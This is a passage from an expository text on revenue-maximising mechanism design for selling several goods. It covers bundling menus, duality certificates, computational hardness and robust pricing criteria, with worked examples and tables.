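- The buyers of good 1 alone, a share (1 − p₁)d, each pay ε more.
- A share d·ε, with x₁ just above p₁, stop buying and no longer pay p₁.
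- A share (1 − p₁)ε, with x₂ just below d, switch to the pair and pay d more.

The total is ε·d·[2(1 − p₁) − p₁], which is zero at p₁ = 2/3. With only one good for sale, the third effect is absent, so the condition becomes (1 − p₁) − p₁ = 0 and the price is 1/2. The single goods cost more here because some buyers who stop buying one at the higher price buy the pair instead. A similar calculation for p₂, with p₁ = 2/3, gives 9d² − 12d + 2 = 0, so d = (2 − √2)/3 ≈ 0.195 and the pair costs (4 − √2)/3 ≈ 0.862.

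| Menu | Buy nothing | Buy one good | Buy both | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each good at 0.5 | 25% | 50% | 25% | 0.500 |
| Pair only, at 0.816 | 33.3% | – | 66.7% | 0.544 |
| Each good at 0.667, pair at 0.862 | 33.3% | 13.0% | 53.7% | 0.549 |

The discount on the pair attracts buyers who value the two goods about equally. For example, a buyer with values (0.45, 0.45) buys nothing at separate prices of 0.5 but pays 0.862 for the pair. Selling the goods individually as well brings in buyers who value one good much more than the other. A buyer with values (0.75, 0.05) would refuse the pair at 0.816, the price when only the bundle is sold, but pays 0.667 for good 1. The single-good options also lose some revenue, since a buyer with values (0.9, 0.1) would have paid 0.816 for the bundle but now buys only good 1 for 0.667. The seller more than makes up for this loss with the additional buyers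 of single goods and the extra 0.045 from everyone who still buys the pair.

Under the last two menus, exactly one third of buyers buy nothing. If a seller facing uniform values adds a small entry fee ε to any purchase, she gains ε times the share who still buy. She also loses the revenue from buyers at the edge of the no-sale region, who stop buying. This loss is 2ε times the region's area, and with uniform values that area equals the share who buy nothing. The gain and loss are therefore equal when one third of buyers buy nothing. With separate prices of 0.5, only a quarter buy nothing, so the seller could raise revenue by adding a small entry fee.

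These calculations give the best menu of this form. Manelli and Vincent's *Bundling as an optimal selling mechanism for a multiple-good monopolist* (2006) proves that no other menu, with or without lotteries, earns more, and gives conditions under which a list of prices is optimal among all mechanisms.

### Shifting the values slightly

Now suppose both values are uniform on [t, t + 1]. Pavlov's *Optimal Mechanism for Selling Two Goods* (2011) solves this case for every t. For t between 0 and about 0.077, the best menu offers the pair at one price and, at a lower price, one good of the buyer's choice plus the other with probability β. As t increases over this range, β rises from 0 to 1, where the two options become the same. For larger t, the best menu offers only the pair, at a price of (4t + √(4t² + 6))/3. The second row below comes from solving Pavlov's equations numerically.

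| t | Cheaper option | Price of the pair | SRev | BRev | Rev |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | One good for 0.667 | 0.862 | 0.500 | 0.544 | 0.549 |
| 0.04 | One good and a 56% chance of the other for 0.790 | 0.894 | 0.541 | 0.599 | 0.600 |
| 0.1 | None | 0.953 | 0.605 | 0.683 | 0.683 |
| 1 | None | 2.387 | 2.000 | 2.208 | 2.208 |

In Pavlov's account, the seller can charge some buyers more for the pair by withholding some of the less-preferred good from others, but she can attract more buyers by giving both goods to everyone who buys. When t is 0, some buyers of a single good have almost no use for the other, so the seller gives up little by withholding it. When t is positive, all of those buyers would pay something for a chance of getting the second good.

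Pavlov calculates that allowing lotteries raises the best menu's revenue by at most about 0.13 per cent. Lotteries also complicate the mathematics. *A Note on Selling Optimally Two Uniformly Distributed Goods* (Giannakopoulos, 2014) solves the same problem without requiring b to be convex. The maximum revenue is unchanged for t = 0 and for t above about 0.092, but in between it exceeds what any menu can earn by up to 0.075 per cent. The convexity condition can therefore bind even for two independent goods with identical, regular distributions.

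*Optimal Mechanisms for Selling Two Items to a Single Buyer* (Thirumulanathan, Sundaresan and Narahari, 2016) solves the problem for independent values that are uniform on any two intervals, which may differ between the goods. The best menu always takes one of eight forms, each with at most four options including "buy nothing". If both values are uniform on [1, 2], the seller should offer only the pair. If one is uniform on [0, 1] and the other on [2, 3], she should sell the goods separately, at 0.5 and 2, for a revenue of 2.25. The buyer's total value has the same distribution in both cases, so the best bundle price earns 2.208 in each. Bundling would therefore lose the seller about 2 per cent in the second case. Every buyer would pay at least 2 for the second good, but a bundle price above 2 would turn some away because they care little about the first.

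### Menus with infinitely many lotteries

Some distributions that look just as simple need far longer menus. Daskalakis, Deckelbaum and Tzamos, in *Strong Duality for a Multiple-Good Monopolist* (2014), consider two goods whose values are independent, each with density 2(1 − x) on [0, 1]. This is a Beta distribution in which low values are more common than high ones. It is regular, and a seller with only one of these goods would do best to post a price of 1/3. With both goods for sale, every optimal menu contains uncountably many lotteries.

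Suppose an option gives good 2 for certain and good 1 with chance a, at price T. Buyers who are indifferent between this option and nothing have a·x₁ + x₂ = T, a straight line with slope −a. A finite menu therefore separates buyers from non-buyers by a border made of straight pieces. *Bounding the Menu-Size of Approximately Optimal Auctions via Optimal-Transport Duality* (2017) points out that part of the optimal border for this distribution is strictly curved, so each point on that part needs its own lottery.

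Thirumulanathan and colleagues derive the curve step by step as x₂ = (2 − 3x₁)/(4 − 5x₁), for x₁ between 0 and about 0.062. A buyer at x₁ receives good 2 for certain and good 1 with probability 2/(4 − 5x₁)². As x₁ increases over this range, the probability rises only from 12.5 to 14.7 per cent and the price from 0.500 to 0.501. A matching set of lotteries gives good 1 for certain and a chance of good 2. All other buyers who purchase anything take the pair, for about 0.553. Revenue is about 0.3311, compared with 0.3309 from the best bundle price alone, so the infinite menu adds about 0.06 per cent. When values are correlated, simple menus can fall much further short of the best menu.

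### Higher values, lower revenue

With one good, the seller's best revenue can't fall when the buyer's values rise, because a buyer with a higher value never pays less in any truthful mechanism. Hart and Reny show that this fails for two goods. In their example, α is a number between 0 and 1/12, and the best menu offers good 1 for 1, good 2 for 2 and the pair for 4:

| Values | Probability | Buys | Pays |
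|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1/4 | Good 1 | 1 |
| (1, 2) | 1/4 − α | Good 2 | 2 |
| (2, 2) | α | Good 1 | 1 |
| (2, 3) | 1/2 | Both | 4 |

Raising α turns some (1, 2) buyers into (2, 2) buyers, so some values rise and none falls. Yet the seller's revenue is 2.75 − α, which falls from 2.75 at α = 0 to about 2.67 at α = 1/12. Revenue falls because a (2, 2) buyer gains 1 from good 1 and nothing from good 2, and so buys good 1 at price 1 instead of good 2 at price 2. Hart and Reny prove that no other menu would earn more, so the seller cannot avoid the loss by changing her prices.

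The pair costs more than the two goods bought separately, so the seller has to stop buyers from buying them one at a time. Some unusual pricing of this kind is unavoidable in any example where raising values reduces the best revenue. Hart and Reny prove that raising values can't reduce it if the best menu for the original distribution has no lotteries and treats the goods symmetrically. The same holds if adding a good never costs more when the buyer is already getting more of the others. Either result covers two uniform goods on [0, 1]. Adding the same amount to every buyer's value for a good also can't reduce the best revenue, which is why revenue rises with t in the shifted example.

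The effect can occur even when the two values are independent and identically distributed, but Hart and Reny's example is much more delicate. Its values lie between 10 and 100, and the best menu has 11 outcomes. Moving a probability of 1/9,000 from 10 to 13 for each good reduces the best revenue from 69.47145 to 69.47126.

The drop is tiny, but the possibility matters to a seller who doesn't know F. Suppose she knows only that buyers' values are at least as high as under some distribution G. With one good, Rev(F) is at least Rev(G), and the best price for G guarantees her that much. With several goods, Rev(F) can be lower than Rev(G), and the best menu for G can earn less than Rev(G) when the true distribution is F.

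### Where the exact answer is known

If the buyer has finitely many possible values, a linear programme finds the best menu, although the programme grows quickly with the number of goods. For continuous distributions, exact solutions cover a short list of cases, nearly all with independent values:

| Values | Best menu | Solved by |
|---|---|---|
| Two or three goods, uniform on [0, 1] | Prices for one good, two goods and so on | Manelli and Vincent |
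| Up to six goods, uniform on [0, 1] | The same form | Giannakopoulos and Koutsoupias |
| Two goods, uniform on any intervals | One of eight forms | Thirumulanathan and colleagues |
| Two goods, exponential with different rates | Contains lotteries | Daskalakis, Deckelbaum and Tzamos |
| Any number of goods, exponential with the same rate | Pair or larger bundle only | Giannakopoulos |
| Two goods, the same Pareto distribution with index at least 1/2 | Pair only | Hart and Nisan |

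The six-good result is in Giannakopoulos and Koutsoupias (2014), *Duality and Optimality of Auctions for Uniform Distributions*. The price of a set depends only on how many goods it contains, and finding the prices means solving polynomial equations whose degree is the number of goods. They conjecture that the same method is optimal for any number of uniform goods, but Deb, lecturing in August 2026, knew of no solution for more than six. Above six, the best menu remains unknown even for the uniform distribution, arguably the simplest in the subject, and the method's revenue is known only to be a lower bound on Rev(F).

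Menicucci, Hurkens and Jeon proved that a seller of two goods should offer only the bundle if no virtual value is negative and the density satisfies a further condition on how fast it changes. The first requirement is much stricter than necessary. For values uniform on [t, t + 1], the lowest virtual value is t − 1, so the theorem applies only when t is at least 1, but in Pavlov's solution the seller offers only the bundle once t reaches 0.077.

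Haghpanah and Hartline's condition depends on how buyers' total value is divided between the goods. *Selling Two Identical Objects* (2020) applies it to a buyer who values a first unit at v₁ and a second at v₂ more. Selling only the pair is optimal if the first unit's share of the total, v₁/(v₁ + v₂), tends to be higher among buyers with a higher total, and not optimal if it tends to be strictly lower among them. Intuitively, a seller adds a single unit to the menu to attract buyers who won't pay for two, but when high-total buyers get most of their value from the first unit, they are the most tempted to switch to it.

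For some smooth distributions, *A Property of Solutions to Linear Monopoly Problems* (Pavlov, 2011) shows that the seller loses nothing by considering only allocations on the boundary of what is feasible. With two goods, if the density meets a condition that uniform values satisfy, every option except "buy nothing" can include at least one good for certain. The seller must still find each option's price and its probability of including the other good.

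### What this means for a seller

Despite these difficulties, the benchmark stays well defined, even when nobody can write down the menu that attains it. In the shifted example, Rev(F) also changes gradually, from 0.549 at t = 0 to 0.683 at t = 0.1. Over the same range, the menu changes much more abruptly, from single goods to lotteries and then to only the pair.

A seller who chooses the wrong form of menu may lose little revenue. If she uses the best menu for t = 0 when t is really 0.1, she earns about 0.665, or 97 per cent of the benchmark Rev(F), even though she offers single goods that the best menu leaves out. The form of the optimal menu for an estimated F is therefore weak evidence about how she should package her goods.

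## Proving an upper limit on multi-good revenue

Exact solutions exist for only a few distributions, but a seller can often find a narrow range for Rev(F) without one. The revenue from any menu is a lower limit. An upper limit requires an argument that covers every possible menu, which she can get from the theory of linear programming. If the upper limit equals the revenue from her menu, that menu is optimal.

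### The seller's problem as a linear programme

Suppose the buyer has finitely many possible types x, with probabilities f(x). The seller chooses q(x) and s(x) for every type to maximise the expected payment Σ f(x)·s(x). With b(x) = q(x)·x − s(x) as before, she faces three sets of constraints:

- Incentive compatibility: b(y) ≥ b(x) + q(x)·(y − x) for all x and y.
- Individual rationality: b(x) ≥ 0 for all x.
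- Every chance in q(x) lies between 0 and 1.

The objective and the constraints are linear in q and s. With two goods and two possible values for each, the programme has four types, 12 unknowns and 12 truthfulness constraints, and a computer solves it almost instantly.

To find an upper limit on a linear programme, one multiplies its constraints by non-negative weights, called multipliers, and adds them up. Cai, Devanur and Weinberg (2018), in *A Duality-Based Unified Approach to Bayesian Mechanism Design*, treat the multipliers as a flow of probability between types. The weight λ(y, x) on the constraint that y does not gain by reporting x is the amount that flows from y to x. The weight λ(x, out) on the participation constraint is the amount that flows from x out of the system. The flow has to balance at every type:

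f(x) + Σ_y λ(y, x) = Σ_y λ(x, y) + λ(x, out).

The flow out of each type must equal its probability f(x) plus the flow in from other types. If this failed for some type, its payment would not cancel from the sum. Nothing else in the sum limits payments, so the upper limit would be infinite.

A balanced flow assigns each type x a generalised virtual value for each good i:

Φ_i(x) = x_i − (1/f(x))·Σ_y λ(y, x)·(y_i − x_i).

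The subtracted term accounts for other types' temptation to choose the option meant for type x. When the seller gives x a better chance of good i and charges x the full value x places on that improvement, x's option becomes more attractive to every type y that values good i more. The multiplier λ(y, x) weights this effect. If y values good i less than x does, the change makes x's option less attractive to y, so the term has the opposite sign.

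### Why the limit holds for every menu

Multiply each constraint by its weight and add them all up. Because the flow balances, the payoffs on the left collapse to the buyer's expected payoff:

Σ_x f(x)·b(x) ≥ Σ_{x,y} λ(y, x)·q(x)·(y − x).

Revenue is the expected value of the goods sold minus the buyer's expected payoff. Substituting the inequality gives

revenue ≤ Σ_x f(x)·q(x)·Φ(x) ≤ Σ_x f(x)·Σ_i max{Φ_i(x), 0}.

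The middle expression is the expected generalised virtual surplus. The second inequality holds because every chance lies between 0 and 1, so this surplus cannot exceed what it would be if the seller included each good when its virtual value is positive and left it out when it is negative. The expression on the right does not depend on the mechanism, so it is an upper limit on Rev(F).

Every balanced flow gives a valid upper limit, though some limits are loose. If all the probability flows straight out, the constraints against misreporting have zero weight, so the virtual values equal the true values and the limit is the full surplus. Linear programming duality guarantees that the best flow gives exactly Rev(F). A mechanism attains the limit for a given flow if every constraint with a positive weight holds with equality and each type receives every good with a positive virtual value for certain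 and no good with a negative one. Goods with a virtual value of zero may be allocated or withheld.

The best flow also shows which lies cost the seller money. Cai and colleagues point out that if the best flow is unique and runs from y to x, a seller who could verify that y is not x would earn more.

### One good again

With one good and possible values a₁ < a₂ < … < a_K, let probability flow from each value to the next one down. The amount that arrives at a_k is the probability that the value exceeds a_k, and everything leaves from a₁. The formula gives

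Φ(a_k) = a_k − (a_{k+1} − a_k)·Pr(v > a_k)/f(a_k),

with Φ(a_K) = a_K at the top. As the gaps shrink, f(a_k) approaches the density times the gap, and Φ becomes Myerson's v − (1 − F(v))/f(v). His virtual value is therefore the generalised virtual value for one particular flow, which uses only the temptation to imitate the next lower type.

Ironing corresponds to an extra flow in a loop. Suppose a good is worth 1, 2 or 4 with probabilities 5/8, 1/8 and 1/4. Prices of 1 and 4 each earn 1, and a price of 2 earns 0.75. The downward flow gives virtual values of 0.4, −2 and 4, and so an upper limit of 1.25. This limit is too high because it includes revenue from serving buyers at 1 and 4 while refusing those at 2. Adding a flow of 1/4 from 1 up to 2 and another 1/4 back down keeps the flow balanced. It raises the virtual value at 2 by (1/4)/(1/8) = 2 and lowers the one at 1 by (1/4)/(5/8) = 0.4,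 so both become zero. The limit drops to 1, which the seller attains with a price of either 1 or 4. The upward half of the loop adds the constraint that a buyer with value 1 must not gain by reporting 2, which the downward flow leaves out.

### A certificate for two goods

In the earlier example, two independent goods are each worth 1 or 2 with equal probability, and separate prices earn 2 while a bundle at 3 earns 9/4. The proof that no menu earns more lets probability flow from higher types to lower ones, reducing the value of one good at a time. The type (2, 2) has probability 1/4, and 1/8 flows to each of (2, 1) and (1, 2). Each of these has 1/4 of its own, so 3/8 flows from each to (1, 1), where all the probability leaves.

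| Type | Flow in from other types | Virtual value of good 1 | Virtual value of good 2 | Contribution to the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| (2, 1) | 1/8 | 2 | 1/2 | 5/8 |
| (1, 2) | 1/8 | 1/2 | 2 | 5/8 |
| (1, 1) | 3/4 | −1/2 | −1/2 | 0 |

For example, good 2 has a virtual value of 1 − (1/8)/(1/4) = 1/2 for type (2, 1). Each good has a virtual value of 1 − (3/8)/(1/4) = −1/2 for type (1, 1). The contributions add up to 1 + 5/4 = 9/4, so the bundle at 3 is optimal among all menus, with or without lotteries.

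The table also shows why separate prices fall short. At a price of 2 each, the constraints that carry flow all hold with equality, but types (2, 1) and (1, 2) each fail to buy a good with a virtual value of 1/2. These types make up half of all buyers, so the seller loses 1/4. At a price of 1 each, everyone buys both goods, including type (1, 1), whose two goods have a combined virtual value of −1. That type has probability 1/4, so the seller again loses 1/4.

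The same flow can prove that a lottery is necessary to maximize revenue. In *The Complexity of Optimal Mechanism Design*, Daskalakis, Deckelbaum and Tzamos (2012) change the example so that good 2 is worth 1 or 3. The best menu then offers both goods for 4, or good 1 with a half chance of good 2 for 2.50. Of the four equally likely types, (2, 1) buys the lottery, (1, 3) and (2, 3) buy both goods, and (1, 1) buys nothing, so expected revenue is 2.625.

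With the same amounts of flow as before, the type (2, 1) has virtual values of 2 and 0, (1, 3) has 1/2 and 3, (2, 3) has 2 and 3, and (1, 1) has two negative ones. The menu attains the upper limit of (2 + 3.5 + 5)/4 = 2.625, so it is optimal. Good 2 has a virtual value of zero for the type (2, 1), so the constraints determine whether that type gets it. The type (2, 3) must be indifferent between its own option and two others. Imitating (1, 3) yields a payoff of 1, and imitating (2, 1) yields a payoff of twice that type's chance of getting good 2, so that chance must be 1/2. A menu without lotteries fails at least one of the conditions for attaining the limit. Each failure lowers revenue by at least 0.125, so such a menu earns at most 2.5, which separate prices achieve.

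The right flow was easy to guess in both examples, but for larger problems Cai and colleagues propose a standard flow that works for any independent goods. It sorts types by their favourite good, the one they value most, and lets probability flow downwards only in that good. If the single-good distributions are regular, each type's favourite good then counts at its Myerson virtual value and its other goods at full value. For the 1-or-2 example, the standard flow gives a limit of 2.75, which is tighter than the full surplus of 3 but well above the true 2.25. However, one can write this flow down for a hundred goods without solving anything, and several proofs that simple mechanisms earn a fixed share of Rev(F) start from it. *On the Power of Determinism in Multi-Item Auctions* (Giannakopoulos and Hahn, 2026) derives tighter ratios from a different dual argument, and Carroll uses generalised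 virtual values when the correlation between goods is unknown.

### Continuous values and optimal transport

The flow method works only with a finite list of types. For a continuous distribution, the seller can round the values to a grid, and Cai and colleagues show that a fine enough grid changes Rev(F) by as little as she likes. An exact proof for continuous values needs a different form of duality, which Daskalakis, Deckelbaum and Tzamos develop in *Strong Duality for a Multiple-Good Monopolist* for bounded values with a smooth density.

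They treat the buyer's payoff function b as the seller's only choice. Expected revenue is the average of x·∇b(x) − b(x), where ∇b(x) lists the slopes of b, which are the chances of receiving each good. Integration by parts removes the slopes and leaves a weighted sum of the payoffs alone. The weights, which the seller can calculate from F, are positive in some places and negative in others, and they add up to zero. For two goods with independent uniform values on [0, 1], the weights are

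- +1 at the point (0, 0);
- +1 spread evenly along the edge where x₁ = 1, and another +1 along the edge where x₂ = 1;
- −3 spread evenly over the whole square.

The seller loses money when buyers' payoffs are higher inside the square. If payoffs are higher only at the outer edges, they rise more steeply just before the edge, so she sells more to the buyers with the highest values.

No slope of b exceeds 1, so for any two types x and y, the difference b(x) − b(y) is at most the distance between them, |x₁ − y₁| + |x₂ − y₂|. If we match every unit of positive weight with a unit of negative weight, each pair adds at most its distance to the seller's revenue, so revenue can't exceed the total distance across all pairs. Finding the matching with the smallest total distance is an optimal-transport problem, like moving earth from heaps into holes.

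Two kinds of move add nothing to the transport cost. Shifting positive weight to a type with higher values cannot lower the weighted sum, because b never decreases as values rise. Spreading positive weight out while keeping its average position unchanged cannot lower the sum either, because b is convex. After the best combination of these moves, the minimum transport cost is exactly Rev(F).

For the two uniform goods, the best menu charges 0.667 for one good and 0.862 for the pair. The transport plan that proves this works separately within each group of buyers:

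| Buyers who take | Positive weight | How it travels | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | Upwards from (0, 0), free | 0 |
| One good | 0.391 | Inwards from the edge, by 1/6 on average | 0.065 |
| Both goods | 1.609 | To types with lower values, by 0.301 on average | 0.484 |

The total of 0.549 equals the menu's revenue. One third of buyers buy nothing because the weights in that group must sum to zero. The +1 at the corner has to cancel −3 times the group's area, so the area is 1/3.

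With one good, the transport plan follows Myerson's virtual values. The net weight that crosses each value v on its way down is φ(v)·f(v). Where φ is negative, weight moves up instead, which adds nothing to the limit. Where φ falls, some weight first has to be spread around its average position, which is a form of ironing. With several goods, this spreading corresponds to the requirement that b be convex. Dropping that requirement can make the limit too high, as it does for some uniform values on [t, t + 1] and when one value is uniform on [4, 16] and the other on [4, 7]. In the second case, the best menu offers the pair for 12 and, for 8, good 2 with a 50% chance of good 1. It earns about 9.78, compared with 9.63 from the best bundle price and 9.33 from separate prices.

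### What a transport plan can certify

Every optimal menu for a bounded, smooth distribution has a transport plan that proves it optimal. For a menu with finitely many options, *Strong Duality for a Multiple-Good Monopolist* turns this into a test that the seller can apply to one option at a time. Among the buyers who choose an option, she must match the positive weight with the negative weight by permitted moves. Weight may move down in any good that the option includes for certain, move up in any good that it leaves out, and spread out without changing its average position. The menu is optimal exactly when every option passes this test.

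This test leads to an unexpected result about bundling when the values of n goods are independent and uniform on [t, t + 1]. For any fixed n, selling only the full bundle is optimal once t is large enough, but for any fixed t, it stops being optimal once n is large enough. For example, with values on [1, 2], a seller of two goods should offer only the pair, while a seller of four or more goods should also offer something else.

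To see why, consider the buyers who refuse the bundle. For the price to be optimal, the +1 at the lowest corner has to cancel the negative weight among them. If the price is at most nt + 1, that negative weight is no more than

(n + 1)/n! + nt/(n − 1)!.

With t = 1 and n = 4, this is 0.875, which is less than the 1 needed to cancel the +1, so the price must be above nt + 1. At such a price, some of the buyers who refuse the bundle value one good at the top of its range, and the seller could gain by offering them that good alone for slightly less than that value. The gain is small when n is large, because the seller then collects nearly the full surplus at the best bundle price. Bundling many goods can therefore be nearly optimal without being exactly optimal.

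The duality theorem is more useful for checking a menu than for finding one. *A Tale of Two Monopolies* (2025) points out that a seller without a candidate menu must guess the right rearrangement of the weights and then solve the transport problem, both in many dimensions and with no general method. In practice, the search usually starts with candidate menus. The requirement that weights cancel within each group rules out most of them and often fixes the prices of the rest.

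### When the exact answer is out of reach

Hart and Nisan stress that when the linear programme is small, the difficulty is in understanding the solution rather than computing it. With many goods, the programme also becomes hard to solve, since 30 goods with two possible values each already produce more than a billion types.

Daskalakis and colleagues proved that finding the best mechanism for independent goods is #P-hard, even for one additive buyer whose value for each good takes only two levels. This means that no efficient method exists, even one that avoids listing all the types, unless every problem in a certain class can also be solved efficiently, including counting how many subsets of a list of numbers add up to a given target. It is also #P-hard to determine whether the best mechanism always or never gives a particular good to a particular type, even if the seller already knows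 that it must be one or the other. The proof treats the multipliers as a flow, as above, and constructs examples where finding the minimum-cost flow requires ranking the sums of exponentially many subsets.

Ruling out lotteries does not make the problem easier. *On the Complexity of Simple and Optimal Deterministic Mechanisms for an Additive Buyer* (Chen, Matikas and colleagues, 2017) constructs examples in which only two lottery-free menus could be optimal. One sells all the goods together at the sum of their low values, while the other sells each good at its high value and the full bundle at a known discount. Deciding which earns more is #P-hard, so there is probably no quick general test for whether separate prices or a single bundle price is optimal.

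The goods in these examples have different distributions. *Optimal Multi-Item Auctions with I.I.D. Values* (Liu, Liu and Wang, 2026) shows that the problem remains #P-hard when the goods' values are independent and share the same distribution, provided that the number of possible values can grow with the number of goods. In that paper's examples, the best mechanism always sells the goods as a bundle at one of two prices, both known in advance.

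To illustrate the idea with two goods, suppose each is worth 1.5 or 2.5 with equal probability. The bundle always sells at a price of 3 and sells three quarters of the time at a price of 4, so either price earns 3 on average. Now suppose that each good can also, very rarely, take one of several values close to 2. Some pairs of these values add up to slightly more than 4 and others to slightly less, and the bundle sells at 4 only for the pairs above 4. Liu and colleagues choose the probabilities so that the better price depends on how many combinations reach the higher price. One can count these combinations by hand for two goods, but counting them for many goods is as hard as the subset problem.

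The proof must also rule out every other menu. Without the rare values, any menu that earns as much as the two prices treats the original types exactly as a random choice between those prices would. Any other menu earns less, and this loss outweighs whatever the menu could gain from the rare types.

These results concern exact answers. In the examples of Liu and colleagues, the two bundle prices differ only minutely in revenue, so a seller who picks the wrong one loses almost nothing. The results do not stop her from bracketing Rev(F) between the revenue of a simple menu and the limit from a convenient flow. For one additive buyer with independent values, the picture is as follows:

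| Goods | Number of goods | Possible values per good | Finding the best mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any distributions | Fixed | Any finite number | Efficient, by linear programming |
| Same distribution | Any | Fixed | Efficient, by symmetry |
| Different distributions | Any | Two | #P-hard |
| Same distribution | Any | Growing | #P-hard |

When the goods are identically distributed, symmetry means the seller only has to know how many goods the buyer values at each level, not which ones. With 30 goods and two levels, this leaves 31 cases instead of about a billion.

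### An explicit solution for two values

When identically distributed goods have only two possible values, the best menu has a formula. Chen and colleagues prove that the seller should offer each good at its high value and the full bundle at a discount, and that lotteries do not increase revenue. Liu and colleagues derive the same menu from a flow and extend the solution to any number of buyers.

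Let each of k goods be worth H with some fixed probability and L otherwise, and let R be the number of goods that the buyer values at H. As in the 1-or-2 example, probability flows downwards one good at a time. For a buyer with r high-value goods, each high-value good has a virtual value of H, and each of the other k − r goods has a virtual value of

L − (H − L)·Pr(R > r)/((k − r)·Pr(R = r)).

This expression rises with r, so the number of high-value goods takes the place of the value in Myerson's problem. Let θ be the smallest r at which the expression is positive, or k if there is none. The seller charges kL + θ(H − L) for the bundle and H for each good alone. Buyers with at least θ high-value goods buy the bundle, and the rest buy only the goods they value at H.

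For two goods worth 1 or 2 with equal probability, the expression is −1/2 at r = 0 and +1/2 at r = 1. Hence θ = 1, and the bundle costs 3, as before. The formula extends the example to more goods:

| Goods | Price of the bundle | Buyers who take only their high-value goods | SRev | BRev | Rev |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 0% | 2 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| 5 | 7 | 15.6% | 5 | 5.81 | 6.00 |
| 10 | 14 | 17.1% | 10 | 12.29 | 12.49 |

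With two goods, nobody buys a single good, so the seller loses nothing by offering only the bundle. With five goods, the best price for the bundle alone is 6, but if the seller also offers single goods for 2, she can raise the bundle price to 7. Some buyers who would have paid 6 for the bundle now buy just one good, but the extra revenue from those who pay 7 more than makes up for the loss.

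## Three ways to score a mechanism when the distribution is unknown

A seller who does not know F can still work out what a mechanism would earn under each distribution in her ambiguity set. To compare mechanisms, she has to reduce all these revenues to one number. Let M(F) be the expected revenue of mechanism M when the buyer's values follow F. Most of the literature uses one of three scores:

- Guaranteed revenue is the lowest M(F) over the ambiguity set.
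- The guaranteed ratio is the lowest M(F)/Rev(F), which counts as 1 when Rev(F) is zero.
- Regret is the highest Rev(F) − M(F).

The seller can aim for high guaranteed revenue, a high guaranteed ratio or low regret. *The Best of Many Robustness Criteria in Decision Making* traces guaranteed revenue to Wald in 1945, regret to Savage in 1951 and the ratio to Karp in 1992.

The ratio and regret both compare a mechanism's revenue with Rev(F), so a mechanism scores badly on them only if another mechanism would have earned much more under the same F. *Monopoly Pricing with Limited Demand Information* (Eren and Maglaras, 2008) describes this as distinguishing "bad market conditions" from "bad decisions". Guaranteed revenue does not make this distinction, because its definition does not include Rev(F). But no mechanism earns more than Rev(F) under F, so none can guarantee more than the smallest Rev(F)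 over the ambiguity set.

### Proving that a guarantee is the best possible

This ceiling often gives a short proof that a robust mechanism is optimal. In the earlier example, two goods are each worth 1 or 2 with equal probability, and here the seller does not know how the values are correlated. Separate prices earn 2 under every joint distribution. If the two values are always equal, Rev(F) is also 2, so no mechanism can guarantee more. Carroll's theorem, discussed below, extends this result to any marginals.

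Sometimes the worst distribution is a mixture of others. Suppose a single good is worth 1 for certain under F, and 2 or nothing with equal probability under G. Rev is 1 in both cases, but the seller needs a price of 1 under F and 2 under G. If she charges 1 with probability 2/3 and 2 with probability 1/3, she earns 2/3 under either distribution. She can't guarantee more, because under a mixture with weight 1/3 on F and 2/3 on G, the value is 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability. Prices of 1 and 2 then both earn 2/3, so Rev of the mixture is 2/3. A mechanism's revenue under a mixture is an average of its revenues under F and G, so adding mixtures to the ambiguity set never lowers what the mechanism guarantees. It can lower the ceiling, here from 1 to the 2/3 that the seller can actually guarantee.

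Game theorists describe such a pair as a saddle point. The seller picks a mechanism, and an imaginary opponent called Nature picks a distribution to minimise her revenue. The pair (M\*, F\*) is a saddle point if

M(F\*) ≤ M\*(F\*) ≤ M\*(F) for every mechanism M and every F in the ambiguity set.

The left-hand inequality means that M\* is optimal for F\*, so it earns Rev(F\*) when the distribution is F\*. The right-hand inequality means that M\* earns at least this much under every other distribution. M\* therefore guarantees Rev(F\*), and the ceiling implies that no mechanism can guarantee more.

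To find F\*, one usually looks for a distribution under which many prices earn the same revenue. Bachrach and Talgam-Cohen (2022) explain in *Distributional Robustness* that revenue is linear in the probabilities the seller assigns to her prices, so if one price in her mix earned more than another under F\*, she would move probability towards it. Nature therefore has to make her indifferent between these prices, which is why equal-revenue distributions appear so often in this literature.

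### One good worth between 1 and h

Hartline compares the three scores for a seller who knows only that a single good is worth between 1 and h, where h is at least e ≈ 2.718. Suppose for now that Nature can choose only distributions F that put all their probability on one value v, so that Rev(F) = v. Allowing other distributions does not change the answers, as explained below.

The best guaranteed revenue is 1. A price of 1 always sells, and no mechanism earns more than 1 when the value is 1.

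*Ratio.* If the only possible values are 1, 2 and 4, Eren and Maglaras's formula gives a price of 1 with probability 1/2 and prices of 2 and 4 with probability 1/4 each. Average revenue is 0.5 if the value is 1, 1 if it is 2 and 2 if it is 4, so it is always half the value.

The same idea works for all values from 1 to h. Let ρ = 1/(1 + ln h). The seller charges 1 with probability ρ and otherwise draws a price p from the rest of the range with density ρ/p. If the value is v, she earns

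ρ + ∫₁ᵛ p·(ρ/p) dp = ρv.

To prove that ρ is the best possible ratio, suppose v is random, with density ρ/v below h and probability ρ at h. A price p earns the fraction p/v of the value whenever v is at least p. The average of this fraction is ρp·(1/p − 1/h) + ρp/h = ρ for every p. No random price can average more than ρ either, so every mechanism has a ratio of at most ρ at some v.

*Regret.* Bergemann and Schlag (2008) solved this case in *Pricing without Priors*. Let δ = h/e. The seller draws a price p between δ and h with density 1/p. If v is below δ, she sells nothing and her regret is v. If v is above δ, she earns v − δ on average, so her average regret is δ. The worst-case distribution is an equal-revenue distribution in which the value is at least p with probability δ/p, for p between δ and h. Every price in this range earns δ on average, and the average value is 2δ, so average regret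 is at least δ under any mechanism.

With h = e² ≈ 7.39, the ratio rule charges 1 a third of the time, and the regret rule never charges less than 2.72. The three rules score as follows:

| Rule | Guaranteed revenue | Guaranteed ratio | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of 1 | 1 | 0.14 | 6.4 |
| Ratio rule | 0.33 | 0.33 | 4.9 |
| Regret rule | 0 | 0 | 2.7 |

When F is known, a random price never beats the best single price. Randomising helps here because the best price depends on the buyer's value, which is unknown. Any single price above 1 has a ratio of zero, because the value may be 1. The best single price for the ratio is therefore 1, which gives a ratio of 0.14. The best single price for regret is h/2, which gives a regret of 3.7.

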